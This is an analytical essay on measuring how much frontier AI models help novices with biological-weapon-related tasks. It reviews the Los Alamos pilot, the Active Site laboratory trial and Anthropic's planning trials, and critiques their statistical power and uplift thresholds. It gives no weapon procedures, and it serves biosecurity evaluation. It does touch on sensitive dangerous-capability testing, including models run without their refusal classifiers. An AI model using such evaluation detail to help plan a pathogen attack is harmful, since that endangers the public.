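Planning trials don't test the practical skill that laboratory work requires. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested that skill at Los Alamos National Laboratory in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and asked them to get harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, a common procedure that took three days. Five participants had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Each participant could try twice.

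On the first attempt, one of the five people in the control group finished all three days, compared with three of the five who had the model. After two attempts, three people in the control group and four with the model had finished. A chemical test then confirmed the right product for two people in the control group and three with the model. The success rate with the model was therefore 3, 1.3 or 1.5 times the control group's, depending on which of these outcomes counts as success.

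Even the threefold difference on the first attempt isn't close to significant, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.26. With one success in the control group, all five people with the model would have had to succeed for the result to be significant.

If the true success rates really were 20% and 60%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about 14% of the time. Even if every novice using the model had been certain to succeed, power would have been 74%, because the control group would often have had two or more successes by luck. So the pilot couldn't have reached the usual 80% power from a 20% baseline, however much the model helped.

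Romero-Severson and colleagues say that the study lacked the power for significant results. They also helped participants who got stuck, which may have obscured the difference between the groups. They argue that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for any uplift trial, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. They would prefer a detailed record of what participants did at each step, including the number and kind of mistakes.

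The case against hypothesis tests has some merit. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Researchers don't need a large sample to learn from that, and it points to a specific weakness that a later model might not have. But the case rests partly on the claim that regulators and designers don't currently face a "go/no-go" decision. Developers with capability thresholds do face one, and they can't use a description of how people used the model to work out how often it makes the difference between failure and success. If people vary a great deal, that is a reason for trials to recruit more participants.

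### Why small trials exaggerate

Low power also distorts significant results, because in a small trial only an unusually large observed effect can reach significance.

If a model's true effect is 0.25 standard deviations and a trial has 25 people per group, the standard error is 0.28 and the observed gain must reach 0.47 to be significant. Any significant estimate will therefore be at least 1.9 times the true effect. About 22% of such trials will produce one, when chance favours the group with the model, and these estimates will average 0.63, or two and a half times the true effect. At a corrected significance level of 0.1%, a significant estimate would have to be at least three and a half times the true effect. With 250 people per group and no correction, the average exaggeration falls to about 8%.

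The Los Alamos pilot would have been an extreme case because, with five people in each group, a gap must be at least 80 percentage points to be significant. The measured gain in any significant result would therefore have been at least 80 points, even if the true gain were 20.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that when researchers in the social and behavioural sciences repeat a study with new data, the effect is typically less than half the original size. Selective publication and differences between studies probably account for some of this drop, but small samples make it larger.

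A significant result from a small trial is better evidence that the model helps than of how much it helps. If the threshold is a doubling, a significant doubling in a trial with a dozen people could easily reflect a true effect well below that. Selecting only the significant results exaggerates the effect, since the estimates from all such trials would average out to the true effect. Developers can avoid this by publishing every estimate with its interval.

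### What keeps the trials small

Recruiting more people would increase statistical power, but it would take many more hours of work. RAND's design allowed up to 240 hours per plan. A trial with twenty times as many teams as RAND's main comparison would take up to 57,600 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work, not counting the time experts need to read the plans. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that a laboratory trial takes weeks to months from design to interpretation, and conclude that developers can't run one for every new release.

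Amazon's trial shows how much work a larger trial takes. Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people, more than 2,000 registered, and the team checked every registrant by hand to find 527 usable participants. Experts then scored each plan four to six times. Because the trial covered four kinds of weapon, the main biological comparison had only 49 people who planned with the model and 90 who planned without it. Those numbers are enough to detect a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations before any correction for multiple tests. That is smaller than the difference a trial with 25 people per group could detect, but it is still not a small effect.

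Secrecy limits the pool of participants further. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that some organisations may use their own employees or only people with a security clearance. Employees of an AI company may be more technically skilled than many of the attackers they stand in for. Developers also have a legitimate reason to withhold some details of the task, which could be dangerous in themselves, but this makes it harder for several laboratories to run the same task and combine their results. Developers can still report the number of participants, since it would be no use to an attacker.

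A trial in which people plan attacks teaches them something about planning attacks, often with a model that doesn't refuse. With ten times as many participants, ten times as many people get that practice. The organisers can screen participants, but can't undo what they learn. Harmless laboratory tasks like the one at Los Alamos mostly avoid this problem.

Small trials are still in use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "small-N" trial that the AI company Reflection ran before releasing its Beam model. Novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with either Beam or a competing model, Kimi K3, without knowing which they had. The result wasn't statistically significant, and Reflection used it as one input to its risk assessment. Comparing two capable models requires more participants than comparing a model with the internet alone, because the difference is likely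 to be smaller.

Organisers who can't recruit more people can try to reduce the noise instead. Halving the standard deviation raises power as much as quadrupling the sample. Mouton and colleagues suggest giving all teams the same background information and making their skills more alike. Organisers can also test the same people with and without the model, so that differences in talent largely cancel out. If a person's two scores correlate at 0.5, this takes about a quarter as many participants in total as comparing separate groups.

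Meta used this design in a separate trial of hacking skills, with 62 volunteers, and again found no significant uplift. Each volunteer did one challenge with only the internet, then a different one with both the internet and Llama 3. Because the model always came second, its effect was mixed up with the effects of practice, fatigue and any difference in difficulty between the challenges. Randomising the order would have reduced much of this problem, although someone who uses the model first may carry what they learned into the round without it.

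## What a null result can rule out: the 2025 laboratory trial

A null result can be good evidence of safety if the data are precise enough to exclude any uplift worth worrying about. A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show whether the data are that precise.

### Testing against the smallest uplift of concern

Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, and they solve it with a non-inferiority trial. Before the trial starts, they choose a margin, which is the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept in return for a benefit such as fewer side effects. The new drug passes if the confidence interval excludes a loss that large. An equivalence trial has a margin in each direction, and the whole interval has to lie between them.

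For weapons uplift only one direction matters, because nobody needs safeguards against a model that makes novices worse. The procedure, which can be called the upper-bound rule, goes like this:

1. Before the trial, the developer fixes the smallest uplift of concern, for example a doubling of the success rate.
2. It runs the trial and calculates a confidence interval for the ratio.
3. If the upper end of the interval is below 2, the trial has ruled out an uplift of concern. If the upper end is 2 or more, it hasn't, whatever the p-value.

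Researchers using this test assume that the uplift is large enough to matter, rather than zero as in a significance test, and look for data that contradict that assumption. The table applies both tests to invented intervals, with a doubling as the smallest uplift of concern.

| 95% interval for the ratio | Is the uplift significant? | Is a doubling ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.5 | no | yes |
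| 0.7 to 5.6 | no | no |
| 1.2 to 1.8 | yes | yes |
| 1.3 to 3.5 | yes | no |

The hypothetical trial with 5 successes against 10 gives the interval from 0.7 to 5.6. This is a null result, like the interval from 0.8 to 1.5, but it is not reassuring. With an interval from 1.2 to 1.8, the model does help, though by less than this developer has decided to worry about.

A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so a developer that uses its upper end has about a 2.5% chance of clearing a model whose true uplift is exactly twofold. A developer willing to accept a 5% chance can use the narrower 90% interval.

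The main attraction of the rule is that a small trial can hardly ever produce a pass. Under the significance rule, a developer that wants to avoid new safeguards does best by recruiting few people. Under the upper-bound rule it needs many. If the model truly makes no difference, and a share p of each group succeeds, the number of people per group that gives an 80% chance of ruling out a ratio of M (at the 5% level) is roughly:

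n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2(1 − p) / [p × (ln M)²]

If 6.6% of people succeed in both groups, a trial needs about 145 people per group to rule out a tripling, 365 to rule out a doubling and 1,065 to rule out a ratio of 1.5. It needs more if the model helps a little, because the true ratio is then closer to the one being ruled out. If the true ratio is 1.3, ruling out a doubling takes about 830 people per group.

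### The Active Site trial

The laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 is the best case to test the rule on, and was the largest of its kind at the time. The nonprofit Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of the 153 novices, 76 had only the internet, and 77 also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. These models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was added in August. Before randomisation, everyone had four hours of training in using language models.

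About four fifths of the participants were undergraduates, and half came from a biological field, so many knew some biology despite having little laboratory experience.

The participants worked on five harmless tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Micropipetting, or measuring tiny volumes of liquid, was a warm-up. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production, with a virus that doesn't cause disease. The last task was measuring a quantity of RNA. For safety, Active Site used unrelated materials for the different tasks, so that nobody carried out one continuous procedure.

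Participants received objectives but no instructions. They had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They had 39 sessions of four hours each and could attempt a task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used the models. Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks as the primary outcome because someone who fails at any one of them cannot make the virus.

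| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

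The percentages for the core tasks reflect four people who succeeded with the models and five who succeeded without them. The success rate was higher with the models on four of the five individual tasks, but every interval includes 1, which means no difference. The clearest sign of help was in cell culture, where the group with the models also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

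### Progress through the steps

Success or failure at a whole task is a crude measure when most people fail, so Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. For 21 of the steps, the share who completed the step was larger in the group with the models. The exception was the last step of molecular cloning. In a separate statistical analysis of each task, the estimated probability that the models helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%.

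This is decent evidence of some benefit, but 21 out of 22 sounds stronger than it is. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has completed the first four, so a lead at the beginning tends to reappear at every later step. Some steps are very early ones, such as starting the task or requesting materials. Participants also chose which tasks to spend time on, so a difference on one task may partly reflect where they put their effort.

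Most people who had the models used them routinely in their work. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% uploaded images. Still, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between weeks two and eight, people with the models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

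People who used the models more heavily weren't significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This isn't strong evidence that heavy use didn't help, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions, and the interval for the effect of heavier use runs from a moderate disadvantage to a large advantage.

### What Active Site and the forecasters expected

Active Site sized the trial for a much easier set of tasks. Based on simulations from a pilot, it assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the group with the models would complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give 90% power to detect the difference.

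Active Site had assumed that 53% of the control group would succeed at cell culture, close to the actual 55%. But it had also assumed that 58.5% would succeed at molecular cloning and 42% at virus production, and the actual figures were 18% and 12%. It had expected the models to help most with cloning, but they did not raise the success rate for that task.

Outside forecasters made a similar mistake. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, taken before the results were in. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without the models and 27% with them. The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virologists, who know the work best,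 were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

Because so few people succeeded, the trial had far less power than planned. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3. Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. From a success rate of 6.6%, an odds ratio of 2 means a rate of about 12%, nearly double, and an odds ratio of 3 means about 17%. The trial would therefore have missed a near-doubling almost two times in three.

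### What the upper end excludes

Once a trial is finished, the interval is a better guide than the power because it reflects the observed results. For the core tasks, its upper end is 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a tripling of the success rate, and also the ratio of 2.8 that Anthropic set as the threshold for its own planning trial, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. The 90% interval, calculated the same way, has an upper end of about 2.2, so a doubling can't be ruled out even if we accept a 5% risk of error. A result at least this unfavourable to the models would occur about 7% of the time if they truly doubled the success rate, and a little over 1% of the time if they tripled it.

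The result looks more reassuring in percentage points. The difference was −1.4 points, with an interval from −9.9 to +6.9. That excludes the roughly 22-point gain in Active Site's plan and the 15-point gain implied by the median forecasts, which were 12% success unaided and 27% aided. But those forecasts also implied a ratio of 2.25, which lies inside the 95% interval. The trial therefore ruled out the absolute gain the forecasters expected but not the relative gain, because they had overestimated how many people would succeed unaided, and the same ratio produces a smaller percentage-point gain from a lower baseline.

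These bounds are fairly fragile. If six people with the models had completed the core tasks instead of four, the upper end of the interval for the ratio would have risen from 2.6 to about 3.5, and the trial would not have ruled out a tripling.

No one set a smallest uplift of concern before this trial. Hong and colleagues ran a superiority trial, which looks for evidence that the models help, and used a one-sided test. Anyone who sets the figure now can declare the models safe by choosing 3 or leave the question open by choosing 2.

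Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures if they hadn't completed the tasks. This is usually conservative in a superiority trial, because people who barely took part dilute any difference between the groups. When the aim is to rule out uplift, the same dilution makes a model look safer than it is. Dilution had almost no effect on the primary outcome here. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the ratio was 0.80, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.64. But some of them may still have used the models very little, and a determined attacker presumably wouldn't ignore the models.

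### Pooling the five tasks

Only nine people completed the core tasks, but there were 279 individual successes across all five tasks. Hong and colleagues used this larger dataset in a Bayesian analysis, which combines data with prior assumptions to give a probability for each possible effect.

Their statistical model has three ingredients. The log-odds that person i succeeds at task j are:

aⱼ + sᵢ + bⱼ × (1 if the person has the AI models, 0 if not)

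Here aⱼ is how easy the task is, sᵢ is how skilled the person is, and bⱼ is how much the AI models help with that task. The five values of bⱼ can differ, but the analysis treats them as draws from one common distribution and estimates its centre and spread from the data. The fewer successes a task has, the further its estimate moves towards that centre, so the estimate for cell culture, which had many, depends mostly on its own data. Statisticians call this borrowing strength, because data from the other tasks make the estimates for tasks with few successes more precise.

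For the core tasks, the pooled estimate was a ratio of 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35), with a 78% probability that the models helped at all. The raw ratio was 0.79. Pooling changed the direction of the result because people with the models did better on most of the individual tasks, and the four-against-five result was too weak to outweigh that.

Hong and colleagues used the same analysis to predict the effect on a "typical" task of this kind that wasn't in the trial. The predicted ratio was 1.42, with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of some benefit.

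Both intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence, so neither confirms the other. The interval from 0.24 to 2.62 is for completing all three core tasks and uses only the nine people who did so. The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 is for a single hypothetical task and uses all five real ones, assuming that their effects are related. The pooled upper limit that corresponds to the primary outcome is 2.35, which does not rule out a doubling.

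Hong and colleagues chose this analysis post hoc, after seeing that few people had succeeded. They fitted four versions and chose the one that best predicted data left out of the fitting. All four gave similar overall estimates, so there is little sign that they picked a version to get a particular result. But the chosen version predicted only slightly better than the one that didn't pool across tasks, and the estimates for individual tasks depended on the version. The data don't strongly support the assumption that the effects are related, which isn't surprising with only five tasks.

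That assumption matters a lot if a developer wants to use the upper end as proof of safety. Of the 279 successes, 217 came from micropipetting and cell culture, the two easiest tasks. If the models helped a lot on a hard task and little on the easy ones, pooling would lower the estimate for the hard task. A developer could still use a pooled analysis, but should specify the statistical model and the smallest uplift of concern before the trial.

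### Three readings of the result

Some people have taken the trial as reassurance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". In a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, calls it very informative because it surprised most experts and established how often novices succeed without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement.

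The results only mildly reassured the forecasters. Parry and colleagues had asked them for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues write that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates, but by their own count 26 lowered them, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

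They also asked what a repeat with newer models would mean if 25% succeeded with the models and 5% without. The median estimate of the outbreak risk was then 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled the risk in the forecasters' eyes. (The question covered accidents as well as attacks, and help for novices would presumably do less to raise the risk of accidents at professional laboratories.)

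The argument that the trial is inconclusive rests on its small number of successes. Hong and colleagues say that the low completion rates "limit informativeness". The argument is right for a developer whose smallest uplift of concern is a doubling, since neither the raw nor the pooled interval excludes a doubling.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, takes the remaining view, that the models gave a modest and uncertain benefit. It describes this benefit as a roughly 1.4-fold improvement in "step-by-step advancement", which isn't quite right, because the 1.42 figure is an estimate for completing a task. The evidence about steps comes from a different analysis.

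The data fit a modest benefit best. The faster success in cell culture, the progress through the steps and the pooled estimate all support this, although they come from the same participants and so don't independently confirm one another. A tripling of the completion rate is unlikely, and a doubling is possible but not the most likely effect. If a developer had decided before the trial that a tripling was the smallest uplift of concern, it could fairly have said that these models, used by these novices for eight weeks, hadn't crossed the threshold.

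The trial's result could not be assumed to hold for later models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND. They found, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, that the models had often given wrong advice. Some commentators had taken the result as proof that the novices were held back by a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that comes from working in a laboratory, in which case better models might not change much.

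The reanalysis focused on molecular cloning, where participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people with the models, 60 requested materials. The original analysis recorded 56 of them as having requested the right ones, but many of those 56 had requested several options that included the right ones. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded at the hands-on part, and 12 of them (41%) did.

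The 41% is probably too high as an estimate for everyone, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. It still suggests that practical skill wasn't the only obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and expect that a new trial could find more uplift. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), also written for SecureBio, warns against relying on inexperience as a safeguard, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

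The trial also has limits in the other direction, because a real attempt would be harder, with or without AI. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one working procedure, and cloning was simpler than it often is in practice. Hong and colleagues conclude that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, partly because people may build better tools on top of the models.

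Four new frontier models came out during the trial. According to METR, setting up and running it took a four-person team more than a year and cost $1.9 million. At METR, Righetti proposes repeating such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each new model.

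## Relative gains: how many times better

Ruling out an uplift of concern requires first defining how large it is, most naturally as a multiple. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that in its trial of bioweapon planning, an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and one of 5 times or more would add significant risk.

### Why a multiplier appeals

Expected harm is proportional to novices' chance of success, so a model that triples that chance and changes nothing else triples the expected harm. A developer can therefore say how many times greater the expected harm would be without knowing how many people would try or how many would die.

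A ratio can also carry over from a proxy task to the whole attempt. Suppose 5% of novices write a workable plan without the model and 10% do with it, and one workable plan in fifty would make it through all the later steps. The chances of success for the whole attempt are then 0.1% and 0.2%. The absolute gain has shrunk from 5 percentage points to 0.1, but the ratio is still 2. This is an advantage because every trial covers only part of the process.

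It depends on two assumptions, though. The first is that the model makes no difference to the later stages. If it also doubled the chance of success at one of them, the overall ratio would be 4. The second is that people who get through planning with the model's help are as good at the remaining work as those who do so without it. That seems doubtful, since the model may help weaker novices through planning who then fail in the laboratory, which would make the overall ratio smaller than 2.

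Both advantages also concern the probability of success. Anthropic's figures came from something else, the average mark that graders gave to written plans.

### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic recruited the 8 to 10 people in each group through two contracting firms, SepalAI and Mercor. All participants could use any software tools while writing their plans, but they got no hints about which would help. The groups with Claude could also use its extended thinking mode and its research tools.

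| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

The ratios differ slightly from those calculated from the rounded scores. The Sonnet 4 group used an early version, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final one, so 1.70 may be too low.

Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. If success means a plan that would work, nobody succeeded with or without Claude, so the ratio of success rates is zero divided by zero. The 2.53 measures how much closer the plans made with Claude came to a good one, according to the rubric.

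Both ratios are below 2.8. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 didn't meet the bar for stronger safeguards, but that Opus 4 was too close to the bar to rule out the need for them, so it applied them to Opus 4 as a precaution.

### How uncertain the 2.53 is

Anthropic was right to treat 2.53 as close to 2.8, and the data aren't really precise enough to distinguish the two. Seeing this requires knowing what the "±" means, which Anthropic doesn't explain. It could be the standard deviation of the individual scores, the standard error of the average, or half the width of a 95% confidence interval.

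For a ratio of two averages m₁ and m₂, whose standard errors are s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately:

√[(s₁/m₁)² + (s₂/m₂)²]

If 13 is the standard deviation and each group had eight people, each average has a standard error of 13/√8, or 4.6 points. The formula then gives √[(4.6/25)² + (4.6/63)²], which is about 0.20, so the 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 3.7. The other readings of the 13 give wider intervals.

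| If "±" is | 95% interval for Opus 4 | 95% interval for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| the standard deviation (eight people per group) | 1.7 to 3.7 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| half the width of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| the standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

The standard error is the least plausible reading. With 8 to 10 people, it would mean that individual scores in the control group had a standard deviation of around 40 points. Scores on a scale from 0 to 100 that average 25% would vary that much only if a couple of people with just the internet wrote nearly complete plans and almost everyone else scored close to zero.

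But the interval for Opus 4 includes 2.8 on every reading. If the true ratio were exactly 2.8, a trial like this would give 2.53 or less about 30% of the time on the standard deviation reading. Opus 4 almost certainly helped, since the 38-point gap is at least four standard errors wide on the two more plausible readings, but the trial can't show that the true ratio was below 2.8. Anthropic would have needed about 190 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% level, that a true ratio of 2.53 is below 2.8.

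The result for Sonnet 4 is less secure than it looks. Its interval stays below 2.8 only if the "±" is a standard deviation. (Anthropic had other evidence that Sonnet 4 was the weaker model, so its conclusion didn't rest on this trial alone.)

Most of the uncertainty in the ratio comes from the control group, because an error of 4.6 points is 18% of that group's average but only 7% of the Opus 4 group's. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.8. In a group of eight, one person scoring 20 points lower would have reduced the average by that much. An organiser who wants a more precise ratio should therefore put most extra recruits in the control group.

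### The ceiling

A more basic problem with the line at 5 times is that five times the control group's 25% is 125%. Ho and Berg (2025) point this out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, and ask whether a model would really have to reach 125% to count as a significant added risk. They allow that the line could make sense if scores can go above 100%, but Anthropic doesn't give the range of possible scores.

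If 100% is the maximum score, the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the control group's score, so the highest possible ratio here is 4. Even a version of Claude that made every novice's plan perfect would have fallen short of the threshold for significant risk.

Anthropic offered an alternative to the 5-times line, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, without defining it. Ho and Berg consider two definitions. One is the difference between the scores, in which case the group with the model would have needed 105%. The other is that difference divided by the score with the model. A little algebra shows that this is the 5-times line again:

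(score with model − control score) / score with model ≥ 0.8

control score / score with model ≤ 0.2

score with model / control score ≥ 5

So on either definition the alternative was as unreachable as the original. A third possibility is that "raw uplift" meant the average score of the group with the model. In its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, Anthropic had committed in advance to treating an average of 80% in that group as a sign of dangerous capability. By that measure, Opus 4 was 17 points short. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this reading, but it is the only one of the three on which a model could have reached the upper line.

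The lower line also becomes unreachable if the control group averages more than about 36%, because 2.8 times its score is then over 100%, so every model passes. A developer could cause this without bad intent, by choosing an easier task or recruiting more capable people. In the Active Site laboratory trial, 55% of the control group succeeded at cell culture, so the ratio for that task couldn't have exceeded 1.8 even if every novice with a model had succeeded. Anthropic had the same problem in a small laboratory pilot in 2024. All eight participants, including those with only the internet, did surprisingly well on basic procedures, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The pilot found no uplift, but the high scores without a model left little room for any.

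A better control group lowers the ratio even when scores are well below the ceiling. In a later trial with PhD-level experts, which concerned a higher threshold than the novice one, Anthropic asked for a protocol to reconstruct a difficult virus and decided beforehand that an uplift above 2 times would be an important warning sign. Participants with Claude Opus 4 had averaged 0.498 out of 1, and those with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.668. The ratio rose only from 1.82 to 1.97, just under 2, because Anthropic had extended the time from two days to four and the control group had improved as well, from about 0.27 to about 0.34. The absolute gain rose by nearly half, from about 0.22 to 0.33. Anthropic was right to compare each group with its own control group, but a developer that looked only at the ratio would have seen very little change.

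Comparing odds instead of scores removes the ceiling. A score of 25% corresponds to odds of 1 to 3, and 63% to odds of about 1.7 to 1, which gives an odds ratio of 5.1. That would have put Opus 4 over a line at 5. Anthropic clearly didn't mean odds, since it calculated 2.53 from the scores, and odds are a strange thing to compute from a rubric score. Still, the same plans fall below the lower line when scores are compared and above the upper line when odds are, so a threshold of "5 times" means little unless the developer specifies the measure.

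### Very low baselines

When the control group does very badly, the ratio becomes far too sensitive to a single person's result. If 1 person in 100 succeeds without the model and 5 in 100 succeed with it, the ratio is 5. One more success in the control group halves it to 2.5, and one fewer makes it infinite.

When one group has no successes, researchers often add half a success to each group before calculating the ratio. If the other group has three successes, the ratio is 3.5 divided by 0.5, or 7. Adding a tenth of a success instead would make it 31, so the ratio depends mostly on the correction they chose.

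In small trials of hard tasks, the control group would often have no successes. At the 6.6% success rate of Active Site's control group, a group of ten would have none about half the time. Scoring plans on a rubric, as Anthropic did, avoids this because almost everyone gets some marks, but the ratio then depends on how the rubric allocates them.

### What is being multiplied

A ratio is meaningful only if zero on the scale means none of the thing being measured. Twenty degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as ten, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. A rubric's zero is somewhat arbitrary too, since it depends on how many marks the graders give for things anyone could find.

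Suppose everyone earned 10 of the 100 marks in Anthropic's rubric. If Deloitte had left those items out, the Opus 4 group would have had 53 marks out of 90 and the control group 15, a ratio of 3.5. If it had instead added another 10 marks that everyone earned, the totals would have been 73 and 35, a ratio of 2.1. The plans and the 38-mark difference between the groups are the same in both cases, but one ratio is above 2.8 and the other is well below it.

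A change of rubric changed one of Anthropic's results. In February 2025, Anthropic ran trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its own employees and with outside participants, who had 12 hours over two days. With the model, the employees' average score rose from 27% to 57% and the outsiders' from 24% to 50%, a ratio of about 2.1 for both groups. Deloitte then updated the rubric, and by May Anthropic was reporting the uplift from the same model as 1.53, while the threshold stayed at 2.8. If the old rubric would have raised the Opus 4 result in the same proportion, that result would have been about 3.5 instead of 2.53. There is no particular reason to expect the change to be proportional, and the new rubric may well be better. But a threshold set for one rubric doesn't automatically suit another, and Anthropic gives no sign of having recalculated it.

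A modest relative gain in score can mean a much larger relative gain in the chance of success. Suppose an attack has five steps, all of which have to work, and the rubric score is the chance of getting each one right. At 25% per step, the chance of getting all five right is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. At 63% it is about 10%, so multiplying the score by 2.5 multiplies the chance of success by about 100.

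Suppose that the model helps with four of the steps but not with the fifth, which no novice can do. The score might still be 2.5 times as high, but the chance of success stays at zero. Between these extremes, a ratio of 2.5 in average marks is compatible with almost any change in risk.

This undermines the best argument for using a multiplier, because expected harm scales with the probability of success and nobody has shown that it scales with marks. The ratio also varies widely by task, even among models of the same generation. It was 4.16 for accuracy on computer-based biology tasks, 2.53 on Anthropic's plans and 0.79 for completing the core laboratory tasks.

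### Where 2.8 and 5 came from

Anthropic first published the lines in February 2025, before Opus 4's results, which is to its credit. It attributed them to "further threat analysis". It had originally derived them for a "real-world" trial that would also test hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. It then applied them to written plans, and called this conservative because a written plan is a much weaker test than a real-world trial.

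That would be conservative if a model multiplied the quality of a plan by more than it multiplied the chance of a real attack succeeding, but the reverse could easily be true. A novice's real chance of success is presumably tiny, so it could grow a hundredfold, while a score that starts at 25% can only quadruple. A threshold meant for real-world success is therefore harder to cross when it is applied to a measure that can't multiply as much.

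Anthropic hasn't published how it arrived at 2.8 and 5. It says that its best estimates of how a trial result translates into real-world uplift "rely on a probabilistic model", but that model isn't public either. It considers some of its thresholds and results too sensitive to release, though it shares the full assessment with outside testers. Whether a 2.8-fold increase in risk is acceptable depends on how large the risk was to begin with. Anthropic must therefore have had some estimate of the risk without AI and some idea of how much risk is too much, but the public has neither figure.

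Taken at face value, the lower line is surprisingly permissive, since a model could nearly triple novices' chance of success and still leave the risk acceptable. Yet Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that even a "relatively modest (but nontrivial) increase" in the risk of such an attack should be a high priority. The two positions are compatible if novices account for only a small part of the total risk. If they made up 5% of it, multiplying their part by 2.8 would raise the total by 9%. The positions are also compatible if Anthropic expects real-world uplift to be much smaller than uplift on paper. Anthropic may have had either explanation in mind, but no one else can check its reasoning until it is published.

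Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is justified because a detailed rubric could help an attacker. They doubt that this explains all of it, since knowing the range of possible scores, for example, wouldn't help an attacker. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta hadn't given clear risk thresholds for any of their individual biological evaluations. Anthropic's thresholds drew this criticism because they were specific enough to check, while a developer that publishes none avoids it. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards.

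A table of results in Anthropic's February 2026 report lists 2.8 as the threshold for the stronger safeguards and omits both the 5 and the 0.8. In 2025, 2.8 was the top of the acceptable range, and Anthropic hadn't classified results between 2.8 and 5. Using 2.8 as the only threshold removes that gap, which is an improvement because no model could have reached 5 on that trial.

The line now matters less. Anthropic no longer runs the trial on its most capable models, and didn't run it on Claude Opus 4.6. Instead, it uses automated tests to compare each new model with Opus 4, and requires the stronger safeguards for any model that is at least as capable overall. It saves the expensive trials for models behind the frontier, where the right level of safeguards is less obvious. It also states its more recent conclusions in words rather than numbers. In the summary of its June 2026 evaluation of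 Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic calls the uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons "limited". A month later, it wrote that it treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, the current name for the novice threshold.

For its strongest models, Anthropic has replaced the multiplier with a comparison to Opus 4, whose measured uplift was below 2.8.

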